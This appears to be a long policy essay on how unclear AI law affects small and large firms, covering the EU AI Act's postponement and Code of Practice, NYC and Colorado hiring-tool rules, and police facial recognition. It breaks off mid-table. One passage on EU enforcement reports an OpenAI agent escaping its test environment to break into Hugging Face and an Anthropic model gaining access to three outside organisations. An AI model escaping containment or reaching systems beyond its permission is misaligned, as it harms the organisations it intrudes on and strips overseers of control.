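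The low maximum fine makes fear of fines alone less likely to drive out small companies. If the CV firm expected compliance to cost €160,000 and risked only a €12,000 fine, it would save money by ignoring the Act. The limit therefore protects careless firms as much as careful ones. But authorities can also order a non-compliant product off the market, which could ruin a company with only one product, and employers may refuse to buy software that could get them into trouble.

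### Whether the postponement helps small companies

The main argument for the postponement is that small companies need the missing standards most. A large company can develop its own methods and pay lawyers to defend them. In August 2026 the CV firm would have had no standards, no final guidelines and perhaps no national authority able to answer its questions. Many of the SMEs that Jarvers and colleagues studied had put off compliance work, so they might not have been ready by the original date.

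In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only given itself more time. Her main criticism is that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and a later date does not change that. If she is right, a small company that would have given up its product in 2026 because of the cost of complying will give it up in 2027 instead. The simpler documentation and quality management rules may reduce that cost, but nobody can tell by how much until the Commission publishes the details.

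Another objection is that the postponement penalises companies that prepared early. Suppose a competitor of the CV firm spent €200,000 to be ready by August 2026. If that money could have earned 10 percent a year elsewhere, spending it 16 months earlier than necessary cost the competitor about €27,000, more than twice the largest fine the CV firm would face. The competitor may also have to redo some of the work when the standards appear. A company that did nothing avoided these costs and learned that deadlines can move, which gives it a reason to wait again.

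Whether the postponement reduces uncertainty depends on what the Commission and the standards bodies finish in 2027. The Commission originally proposed to start the duties only once standards and other support were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Parliament and the member states made those dates fixed instead. Companies can now plan for a definite date, but the duties will start then even if the standards aren't ready, unless legislators change the law again. The postponement has probably kept some small companies from leaving the market, though the least prepared companies have benefited most.

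The rules on existing products also reward companies for launching products before the law is clear. A high-risk system that is already on the market when the duties begin does not have to meet them until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. One lawful sale before the deadline is enough to exempt later sales of the same version. The CV firm could therefore launch its software in November 2027 and keep selling it to private employers without meeting the high-risk requirements, while a competitor that waited for the standards and launched in 2028 would have to meet them all.

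This advantage may not last long for AI software, which companies update often. It is unclear whether replacing the underlying model would count as a significant change in design. The CV firm may not get to choose when to replace the model, because the developer that licenses it can withdraw the old version.

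## The EU AI Act and the largest model developers

The CV-screening firm in the last section depends on a model from a much larger company, which has had its own duties under the AI Act since August 2025. Most of the largest developers have stayed in the European market, as we would expect if unclear rules mainly deter small and careful firms. But Meta refused to sign a code meant to explain the rules, and both Meta and Apple have held products back from Europe, citing legal uncertainty.

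### The duties and the Code of Practice

Article 53 of the Act covers every provider of a general-purpose AI model. The provider must document the model, inform the companies that build on it, have a policy for respecting EU copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses such a risk. Providers of systemic-risk models must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft.

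Much of the Act's wording is open to interpretation. It requires a "sufficiently detailed" training summary and "adequate" cybersecurity, and developers can reasonably disagree about what both terms mean. The Act therefore provides for a code of practice to explain what developers should do. *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* (Jackson, 2025) reports that the Code was due on 2 May 2025 but came out on 10 July, which left developers 23 days to study it before the duties began.

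According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts wrote the Code after consulting companies and others. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers, and its safety and security chapter is for those whose models carry systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. A developer that signs can demonstrate compliance by following the Code, and the Commission promises it less paperwork and "more legal certainty" than with other methods. That assurance is weaker than the legal presumption that comes with a harmonised standard, but any provider can sign the Code, whereas a sandbox admits only selected firms. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

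### Who signed and who refused

About 26 companies were among the first to sign (Euronews, 2025). They included Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as younger European companies such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Anthropic also signed in full. TechInformed noted that the list included no Chinese companies. The Commission's list has since shrunk to 21 full signatories, for unclear reasons.

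xAI, the developer of the Grok models, signed only the chapter on safety and security and accused the Code of "overreach". It has to prove in some other way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained of ambiguity, saying the Code "introduces a number of legal uncertainties for model developers", and of strictness, saying its measures go far beyond the Act (Euronews, 2025). A code that explains a law can create new doubt if developers don't know whether regulators will hold them to promises the law would not have required. Meta also had a simpler reason to refuse, since a company that has not signed is still bound by the Act but remains free to argue for a lighter reading of it.

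Start-ups and large companies both signed the Code, so size does not explain who signed, though it may explain who could comfortably refuse. A developer that does not sign has to design its own proof of compliance and defend it to the Commission. Meta can easily bear that fixed cost, but for a start-up, signing is probably the cheaper way to reduce doubt about compliance.

### Enforcement since August 2026

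For the first year, the Commission could not penalise anyone under these rules. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. In September, a spokesman said the Commission could also recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The AI Office's first formal requests for information are dated 24 August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the supervision before then as very cooperative. Its author, Mätzler, is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, so he saw it first-hand. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked some of the most advanced developers how they prevent model theft, how much access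 they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. It had approached developers that had not published the required training summary or had ignored informal questions.

Some developers had apparently stayed on the market for a year without meeting a duty that clearly required them to publish something, even if it was vague about the detail. This looks more like a response to weak enforcement than to unclear wording. The Commission has not named the companies, so it is not known how large they were or whether they were unusually careless.

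OpenAI and Anthropic have faced the most public questioning. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents that the Commission judged insufficient. Both companies had signed the Code in full, so signing it does not reliably show that a developer is careful.

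The incidents exposed a gap in the Act's scope. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, but lawyers dispute whether the Act covers an agent that escapes from a test. This uncertainty matters most to the few developers that train the most capable models, and it benefits them until a court or the Commission resolves it.

They also have reason to doubt how much the Commission can check. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a figure of about 40 for the AI safety unit in the autumn. In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, including how many incidents had occurred and how the companies had changed their safety practices. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter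 urging the EU to follow such requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines if necessary.

### Products held back from Europe

Large companies have sometimes stayed out, as small ones would be expected to under this argument, but in the best-known cases they did not blame the AI Act.

| Company and date | Held back from the EU | Law it blamed | Still available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, June 2024 | Apple Intelligence and two other features | Digital Markets Act | Other new features |
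| Meta, July 2024 | Multimodal Llama models | GDPR | Text-only Llama models |
| Apple, June 2026 | Siri AI on iPhones and iPads | Digital Markets Act | Siri AI on Macs |

Axios' *Meta won't offer future multimodal AI models in EU* (2024) quotes Meta as blaming "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment" for its decision to withhold the models, which process images, audio and video as well as text. Meta's difficulty was with training on Europeans' data under the GDPR. The company said it had briefed regulators months before announcing that it would train on public Facebook and Instagram posts, and had received little feedback. It sent users more than two billion notices explaining how to opt out. In June 2024 it had to pause the training, and a few weeks later regulators across the region sent it dozens of questions.

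Britain's data protection law is nearly identical to the GDPR, yet Meta planned to release the model there, saying it did not face the same uncertainty. If the duties were the same in both places, their strictness on paper cannot explain the different decisions. This is unusually good evidence that doubt about how a law will be interpreted can affect a very large firm, though it is not conclusive, because Meta may have expected British regulators to be more lenient as well as more predictable. Meta also said that Google and OpenAI were already training on European data, so the same law had not stopped its competitors.

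Apple's case became less about ambiguity over time. The Digital Markets Act is an EU competition law that requires the largest platforms to open parts of their products to rivals. In 2024 Apple cited "regulatory uncertainties" under this law as its reason for withholding Apple Intelligence from the EU, according to TechRadar's *Apple won't bring Apple Intelligence to EU 'over regulatory uncertainties'*. Apple Intelligence reached European iPhones in spring 2025. When Apple withheld its new Siri assistant in 2026, it had already spent months talking to regulators, and it complained in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* that they had accepted none of its proposals. By Apple's account, reported in The News International's *Apple Blocks Siri AI on EU iPhones, Here's Why* (2026), the Commission's reading of the law would force it to give rival assistants the same access to messages,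 purchases and apps. If that account is accurate, Apple knew what the Commission wanted and was objecting to the law's strictness rather than its ambiguity.

Not every delay in launching an AI product in the EU has a legal cause. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced on 7 December that the company's personal AI agent was available in the EU. iTouch.hu's *Meta Muse AI ügynök elérhető az EU-ban* (2026) dates the American launch to 8 September and the British one to November. Translation and testing could explain the three-month gap between the American and EU launches as easily as the law could.

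### Who loses when a large supplier stays away

Meta releases its Llama models for other companies to download and build on, so its decision also determined which of them could use the models. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds rights to the multimodal models from people living in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. People in the EU may still use other companies' products that contain the models.

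Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains what this means for developers and says the same restriction applies to Llama 3.2 and 3.3. A company based in New York can build a product on the multimodal models and sell it in France, even if engineers in its Paris office do the work, but a French start-up cannot use the models. Axios reported in 2024 that Meta's decision might also keep non-European companies from selling such products in Europe, but the terms allow those sales.

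A French start-up may understand the law and be willing to accept the legal risk, but still lose access to a model because the developer is unwilling to accept that risk. The effect resembles websites dropping small vendors after the GDPR, except that here the supplier makes the decision and its customers lose out. The decision excludes companies because of their location, regardless of their size or how careful they are. The start-up can still use another developer's model, so the harm depends on how good the alternatives are.

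### Caution or bargaining

Withholding a product protects a company from penalties, but it also puts pressure on regulators, because customers and local businesses notice what they are missing. Meta had good reason to be cautious in July 2024, since it had just had to stop its training and regulators had not yet told it what they would accept. It also campaigned publicly. GZERO Media's *Meta and Co. ask EU to sync on AI laws* describes an open letter in which Meta, Ericsson, Spotify and other companies complained of "inconsistent regulatory decision making" and warned that Europe was falling behind. The letter focused on open-source and multimodal models, both priorities of Meta.

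A company's actions after regulators clarify the rules might reveal its motive. In May 2025 the Irish data protection authority allowed Meta to train on Europeans' public posts, yet Meta did not lift the restriction on its multimodal Llama models. This suggests that legal uncertainty about training data was not the only reason for the restriction. But Meta may have had other legal concerns, or no commercial reason to rewrite the terms of older models.

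Both motives were probably present, and they reinforce each other, since a company gives up less by being cautious if caution also improves its bargaining position. Only a company whose product Europeans would miss can bargain this way. If the CV-screening firm withdrew its software, no commissioner would hear about it. A large company can also hold back one feature in one region and earn money from everything else, whereas a small firm with one product has to choose between selling it and closing.

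Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, expected multinational companies to comply rather than leave the EU because of the size of its market. They also thought that the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act could affect how large technology companies deploy AI in Europe more than the AI Act would. The cases so far fit both expectations. The companies withheld particular products, but none left the market.

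### How organisations help define vague laws

Companies that keep operating under an unclear law may also influence how it is interpreted. Raskolnikov described how this happens through tax lawyers' advice. The sociologist Lauren Edelman had already developed a broader theory in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), a study of how employers responded to civil rights law.

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but gave little detail on what employers had to do to comply. Employers wanted to look compliant without giving up control over hiring and promotion, so they set up equal opportunity offices, wrote policies and created grievance procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended these measures to other employers as protection against lawsuits, and they became normal practice. Judges needed a way to recognise a fair employer and began to treat them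 as evidence of compliance, so employers helped determine what the law required of them.

Edelman called many of these structures symbolic, because an employer could have a grievance procedure and still discriminate. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), she and her colleagues examined about a thousand federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly deferred to such structures, often without asking whether they worked.

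Edelman argues that when the law is vague, a practice can acquire legal force because many organisations have adopted it, before anyone has shown that it achieves the law's purpose. This can happen even when a personnel manager sincerely believes in a grievance procedure, and some procedures do help employees.

### The committees writing the AI Act's standards

The AI Act formalises part of this process. AI systems that meet its harmonised standards are presumed to comply with the legal requirements those standards cover, so industry practice written into a standard gains legal weight without judges having to accept it gradually. Whoever writes the standards therefore settles much of what "appropriate" accuracy or oversight means. Joint Technical Committee 21, which two European standards bodies set up in 2021, is responsible for writing them.

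National standards organisations, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France, send experts to the committee's working groups, where most of the drafting happens. Only the national organisations vote on the final text. The EU funds groups that represent consumers, workers and small businesses, and these can comment on drafts but not vote.

In *Bias Baked In* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 members of the committee and found that 55 percent of them came from companies or consultancies and 9 percent from civil society. This fits the first step of Edelman's theory, but a head count is a crude measure of influence. Companies disagree with one another, consultants may have many kinds of client, and one persuasive expert can have more influence than several silent ones.

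Taking part mainly requires time, though some national organisations also charge fees, and experts or their employers usually pay for travel. Sending one person for one day a week takes about 7 percent of a three-person firm's working time, but only 0.001 percent of a 20,000-person company's. The companies that Kilian and colleagues interviewed were already worried about unequal influence over the standards. A small firm can leave the work to a trade association, but the association may not share its interests.

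Little is known about what companies have gained from their effort. A good test would compare each draft with the companies' proposals, but much of the drafting takes place in private. The standards are also late, so there are few results to examine. The first, on quality management, is largely about written procedures. Edelman worried about this kind of structure because a firm can have all the procedures and still sell a poor product. Until regulators start enforcing the high-risk duties, it won't be clear whether they will check more than the paperwork.

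The Commission limits the companies' power. It sets the committee's task, assesses each standard before it takes legal effect, and can write its own specifications if the standards bodies fail to deliver.

A practical reply to critics of the committees is that they need technical expertise. People who have built AI systems know which tests are feasible and which are easy to game. Without them, a committee might write requirements that nobody could meet, which would hurt small firms most. This justifies including company engineers, but not giving them a majority. Public money could pay for more academics and small firms to attend.

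The Code of Practice was an attempt to put independent experts in charge of drafting, but Meta and xAI were free to reject what the experts wrote. The companies that signed in full have since gained a further role in interpreting the Code through a Signatory Taskforce. The Commission's AI Office chairs the taskforce, which is meant to ensure that companies apply the Code consistently. Meta remains free to disagree with the Code but has no seat on the taskforce as a signatory.

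### Why small deployers may choose large suppliers

Doubt about the law can also affect which supplier customers choose. A small business may not be able to judge which AI suppliers comply, so it looks for one that will take on the legal risk. In September 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over its AI assistants' output and to pay any resulting damages, provided they had used its built-in safeguards. Google and OpenAI made similar promises within about two months.

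Such a promise can decide a purchase. In a hypothetical case, a small supplier charges €10,000 a year, and a large one charges €25,000 for an equally good product but would pay any legal claim itself. The customer thinks there is a 2 percent chance of a €1 million claim, which adds €20,000 to the expected cost of the small supplier's product and brings it to €30,000.

| | Small supplier | Large supplier | Cheaper choice |
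|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear law, 2% chance of a claim | €30,000 | €25,000 | Large supplier |
| Clearer law, 0.5% chance of a claim | €15,000 | €25,000 | Small supplier |

The small supplier could offer the same promise, but a firm with €100,000 in assets can't pay a €1 million claim. Such a firm, which Shavell calls judgment-proof, loses customers even if it is careful, because its promises are worth no more than its assets. Insurance could solve the problem if an insurer were willing to cover the risk, but an unclear law makes the risk harder to price.

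However, the promises mainly cover copyright and other intellectual property claims. An employer that unlawfully rejects applicants with the help of an AI tool would normally have to deal with the discrimination claim and any fine under the AI Act on its own.

Documentation can influence a customer's choice of supplier as much as money can. The Code's transparency chapter includes a standard form for describing a model, so a business that builds on a signatory's model knows roughly what information it will get. From December 2027, certain deployers of high-risk systems will also have to assess how those systems affect fundamental rights, using a template that the Commission is still drafting. The Act lets a deployer rely on an existing assessment by the provider in similar cases. A large supplier can prepare one assessment and give it to thousands of customers, while a small one has to spread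 the same work over a few. A known brand may also help, because a manager who picks a famous supplier is less likely to be blamed if something goes wrong.

No study seems to have measured whether any of this changes what small businesses buy. Websites tended to keep the largest vendors after the GDPR, but those vendors may also have had better products, and the largest AI suppliers may too. A convincing test would track customers' purchases before and after a supplier introduced a legal guarantee, and compare customers whose use of AI put them at high risk of copyright claims with customers who faced almost no risk.

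## Hiring software under New York City and Colorado law

An employer unsure whether a law covers its hiring software can comply, stop using the software, or decide that the law does not apply and carry on as before. Interviews with auditors suggest that most companies took the last option when New York City began to require bias audits of some hiring tools in 2023. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect, so the evidence from Colorado is mostly about what companies and consumer groups wanted.

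### What Local Law 144 requires

New York's city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021. After two postponements, it took effect in July 2023 under the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, describe it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial software. It applies to tools that use machine learning or similar methods to score, rank or classify people for hiring or promotion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists an employer's three main duties:

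- have an independent auditor test the tool every year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity
- post a summary of the results on its website
- notify candidates that it will use the tool, and of the characteristics the tool assesses

The duties fall only on employers and employment agencies, although most employers rent these tools from outside vendors.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. Suppose it advances 60 of 200 men and 45 of 180 women. The selection rates are 30 and 25 percent, so the impact ratio for women is 25/30, or 0.83. If the tool only gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a possible sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 still complies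 with that law, though it may be breaking others.

The city's rules specify the numbers an audit must report but leave much of the method open. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) point out that auditors must decide for themselves how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### How the same software can be inside or outside the law

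The law covers a tool only if the employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under the DCWP's rules, this means that the employer does one of the following:

- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including human judgment

Coverage therefore depends on both what the software does and how an employer uses it. In a hypothetical example, two employers rent the same tool, which scores applicants from 0 to 100.

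| | Employer A | Employer B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the software's score | 40% | 30% |
| Weight of the interview | 30% | 40% |
| Weight of work experience | 30% | 30% |
| Needs a bias audit | Yes | No |

If the software unfairly scores an applicant 50 points too low, the applicant's overall score drops by 20 points at Employer A and 15 at Employer B. The harm is similar, but only Employer A has to test for it.

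The test is clear when weights are fixed like these, and Employer B is outside the law because the law is lenient. The test becomes ambiguous in practice because few recruiters use fixed weights. A manager who sees the score before an interview may not know how much it affected the decision, and nobody outside the company can check. Applicants have no formal way to challenge an employer's conclusion that its tool is exempt. Reid Skibell, a lawyer quoted by Law360, said that employers can in effect "unilaterally opt out". The EU's draft guidelines on high-risk systems give employers less room to exempt their hiring tools this way.

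*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) analysed 46 public comments on the city's draft rules and interviewed 16 auditors and other experts. Civil society groups had often asked the city to drop the words "substantially assist", warning that employers would use them to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters wanted to keep the words, and the city did. Interviewees who knew how the law was drafted said that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition. If they are right, some companies helped to shape a test that they later had to apply to themselves.

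One argument for the test is that employers can leave the law's scope by giving software less say over whom they hire, which may be a good result. But they can also leave it by describing the same process differently.

### What employers published

Wright and colleagues recruited 155 students to search for audits and notices as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023 the students checked 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. Most of the employers had hired Cornell University graduates, so the sample overrepresents professional jobs.

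| Employers | Number checked | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The lack of a visible audit does not prove that the other 373 employers broke the law. Some may use no such tool, or may have correctly decided that theirs is exempt. Others may be unaware of the law, still looking for an auditor, or withholding a bad result. Some may have published audits that were too well hidden for the students to find. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that violate the law.

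Of the 26 employers that replied when the researchers contacted them to check their findings, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some may have been right, but a few public notices suggest that other employers misread the law's test or stretched its meaning. Several announced that they did not rely solely on automated tools, but that alone does not exempt them. Another overcomplied by publishing an audit with a disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

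A longer search found more audits, but they were still rare. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 audits in 44 reports published by early November 2024. It found audits for only about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, although more than 98 percent use software to track applicants. This gap overstates possible evasion because some of the software does not score anyone and some of the companies may not hire in New York. Still, companies this large can easily afford an audit, so cost is unlikely to explain why so few published one.

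### How the city enforced the law

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints to find violations, but applicants rarely know whether an employer used a tool, let alone how much weight the employer gave the score. A December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller called the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, 75 percent of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department.

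The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, explain that the department took the 32 names from published research on employers that had posted audits. It therefore checked companies that had at least tried to comply and overlooked those that had published nothing. Their employer, a consultancy that sells such audits, would gain from stricter enforcement.

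The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its resources were limited. But we would expect little evidence, however many employers break the law, when applicants can't recognise a violation and most complaints are misdirected. The department fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another, and promised better handling of complaints and closer reviews of audits. It declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. An employer that publishes nothing would therefore remain fairly safe from enforcement, and would face less scrutiny than one that publishes an audit.

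Enforcement may have become stricter since then. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has a larger budget, more staff and a new research division. Its commissioner since early 2026, Sam Levine, previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale lists algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. However, the department also wants to pursue hidden fees, personalised prices and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, so how much of the new capacity will go to Local Law 144 is uncertain. The city council has separately ordered a study of how such tools affect employees (City of New York, *Local Law 25 of 2026*, 2026).

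### Why publishing was riskier than silence

An employer that published an audit paid for the work and gave regulators and lawyers statistics they could use against it. Neither the city nor the federal government offered protection from discrimination claims in return. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for audits of tools covered by the law and then declined to publish them. Wright and colleagues describe an employer that took down an audit showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

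The penalties were low enough to make withholding a poor audit attractive. Each violation costs up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 for a full year. If an employer thinks publishing a poor result would add 2 percentage points to its chance of losing a $5 million discrimination case, the expected cost of publishing is $100,000. Withholding the audit would then be the better financial choice unless the employer saw at least an 18 percent chance of paying the maximum penalty for the year. This calculation is uncertain because the law does not specify whether to count violations per tool, per job posting or per applicant.

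The published results suggest, but do not prove, that employers with poor results stayed silent. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, yet auditors believed that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. The gap may also exist because some audits measured bias badly. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that a person acting in bad faith could easily choose data that gave excellent results.

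Missing data can also make an audit look better than it should. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.9. It also advances 10 of 50 applicants whose sex the employer does not know. If all 50 were women, the true ratio would be about 0.73. Gerchick and colleagues show that missing data could often conceal a ratio below 0.8.

The employers that published were therefore not necessarily the most careful. Some were probably careful, while others had good results or wanted the publicity. But the law put careful employers at a disadvantage. An employer that tested its tool and found a problem had to publish the evidence or break the law, while one that declared itself exempt could avoid testing. When banks left government-insured mortgages, other lenders replaced them. Here, the less careful employers did not have to replace anyone and could keep using the same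 software with less scrutiny.

### Colorado's duty of reasonable care

Colorado's AI Act of May 2024 applied to systems that made, or were a "substantial factor" in, important decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and health care. It aimed to protect people from discrimination by these systems. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, developers and deployers had a broad duty of reasonable care and had to assess their systems' impact every year.

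"Reasonable care" is the kind of uncertain standard that Calfee and Craswell modelled. The Act reduced the uncertainty by creating a presumption that deployers had used reasonable care if they carried out more specific duties, such as running a risk-management programme. But the state's attorney general could rebut the presumption, so a deployer could carry out all of these duties and remain unsure whether it had done enough.

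Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees did not need a risk-management programme or their own impact assessments, as long as they used a system as its developer intended and did not train it on their own data. This exemption removed much of the fixed cost for small firms, but they still owed reasonable care, the vaguest of the duties. Even a 30-person firm would lose the exemption if it trained a hiring tool on its own past decisions.

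Byte Back (2026) reports that critics objected to the Act's broad scope, its burden on businesses and its "compliance uncertainty". These objections concerned both the Act's strictness and its ambiguity. Governor Jared Polis had signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They failed to agree on changes in 2025 and only postponed it to June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* reports that xAI then sued to block the Act, the US Justice Department intervened, and a federal court issued an injunction.

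On 14 May 2026, less than seven weeks before the Act was due to take effect, Polis signed a law that repealed and replaced it. The table draws on a comparison in Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*.

| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | The tool makes the decision or is a "substantial factor" | The tool "materially influences" the decision |
| General duty of care | Reasonable care | None |
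| Impact assessments | Yearly | None |
| Planned start | February 2026, later June 2026 | January 2027 |

In early December 2026 neither version was in force. The new law was due to begin on 1 January. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave that date in late November, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) had noted in May that xAI's lawsuit could delay the law. Like the AI Act's postponement, the change put companies that had prepared early at a disadvantage.

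### How much influence is material

The new law replaces the general standard of reasonable care with specific duties that are clearer but less strict. Deployers must tell people when they use an automated tool for an important decision. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain it and the tool's role, and the person can correct wrong data and ask for a human review.

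Deployers must still decide whether the law covers them. In August the attorney general's office proposed both a low and a high threshold for "materially influence", as 葉 (2026) reports in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*. The tool's output must be more than a trivial factor, for example because it scores, ranks or recommends people. Employer B, whose software counts for 30 percent of the decision, would probably be covered under the low threshold and perhaps under the high one. Colorado's test therefore gives employers less room than New York's to exempt themselves by changing how much the software counts.

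### What businesses and consumer groups asked for

The attorney general's October draft kept the January start date. Business groups objected at a hearing on 26 October. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, set out the requests of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation:

- at least 12 months to comply after the final rules appear, or else a grace period or staged deadlines
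- a narrower presumption about when a tool materially influences a decision
- an estimate of what the rules will cost businesses

The attorney general had offered to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations." Crenshaw replied that this promise did not define such violations and would not bind later enforcement decisions. Large companies' dislike of vague enforcement is consistent with Baker and Raskolnikov's theory, though the Chamber also wanted less demanding rules. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports similar complaints from technology, banking and other business groups.

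It is harder to tell what small firms wanted, because the Chamber represents businesses of all sizes. A request for 12 more months could help a small firm without a legal department as much as a large one with many systems to check. Until 2030, the new law gives all deployers 60 days to correct a violation, unless it was intentional or repeated. This protects a firm that misunderstands the rules, but it also lets a less careful one wait to fix a problem until the attorney general notices it.

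In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), the privacy organisation EPIC criticised the removal of safety and testing requirements in May. In October, EPIC joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in urging stronger rules under the new law.

### Whether any employer gave up its software

Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many in the technology industry feared the 2024 law would lead companies to avoid Colorado. That prediction came from people with an interest in changing the law, and it was more about the law's requirements than its vagueness. There is no good evidence that any deployer left the state because of the law. Nobody had to comply with it before its repeal, though some may have cancelled plans in anticipation.

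In one documented case of partial withdrawal, an employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City, to comply with Local Law 144. It is not known how large the employer was, or whether the cost of an audit, the risk of publishing the results or doubt about what the law required deterred it most.

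## Facial recognition sold to police

In June 2020 IBM, Amazon and Microsoft, all among the largest companies in the world, announced that they would stop or suspend sales of facial recognition to American police. Clearview AI, a small New York start-up, kept selling it. The case shows that smaller firms are not always more cautious than larger ones. It is limited evidence about the effect of unclear law, because the three large companies had little police business to lose and several other reasons to give it up.

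### American law in 2020

No federal statute governed police use of facial recognition in 2020. In most of the country, a department could buy the software and search a suspect's photo against its mug shots without telling anyone. San Francisco had banned its own agencies from using the technology in 2019, and Oakland, Boston and several smaller Massachusetts cities had done the same by the end of June 2020. Washington State had passed a law allowing police to use it under conditions such as public reporting and testing, but it did not take effect until July 2021.

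For most suppliers, the law was permissive rather than ambiguous. A company that wanted to sell to police in Texas or Florida had little reason to doubt that it could. It might have been unsure what Congress would do next, as Democrats had just proposed limiting federal officers' use of the technology. Clearview's legal position was less certain, because nobody knew how courts would apply existing privacy statutes to a database of faces copied from the internet.

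### What the three companies announced

IBM acted first, on 8 June. According to Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020), IBM's chief executive told Congress that the company no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition and opposed its use for mass surveillance and racial profiling. He called for a "national dialogue" about whether police should use the technology, but did not promise to return to the market if Congress passed a law.

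Two days later Amazon suspended police use of its software, Rekognition, for one year. Security Sales & Integration's *Amazon Halts Police Use of Facial Recognition Software for a Year* (2020) quotes the company as hoping the pause would give Congress "enough time to implement appropriate rules". Organisations that rescue trafficking victims or look for missing children could keep using it. Amazon didn't explain the timing, and Courthouse News noted it was unclear whether the pause covered federal agencies.

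Microsoft made the most explicit link to legislation. Its president, Brad Smith, said on 11 June that it would not sell facial recognition to American police departments until there was a national law "grounded in human rights" (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*). The company had been asking for federal rules since 2018.

| Company | What it gave up in 2020 | Condition for returning | Later developments |
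|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | General-purpose facial recognition | None stated | Won a British government contract in 2023 for a biometric system that includes face matching |
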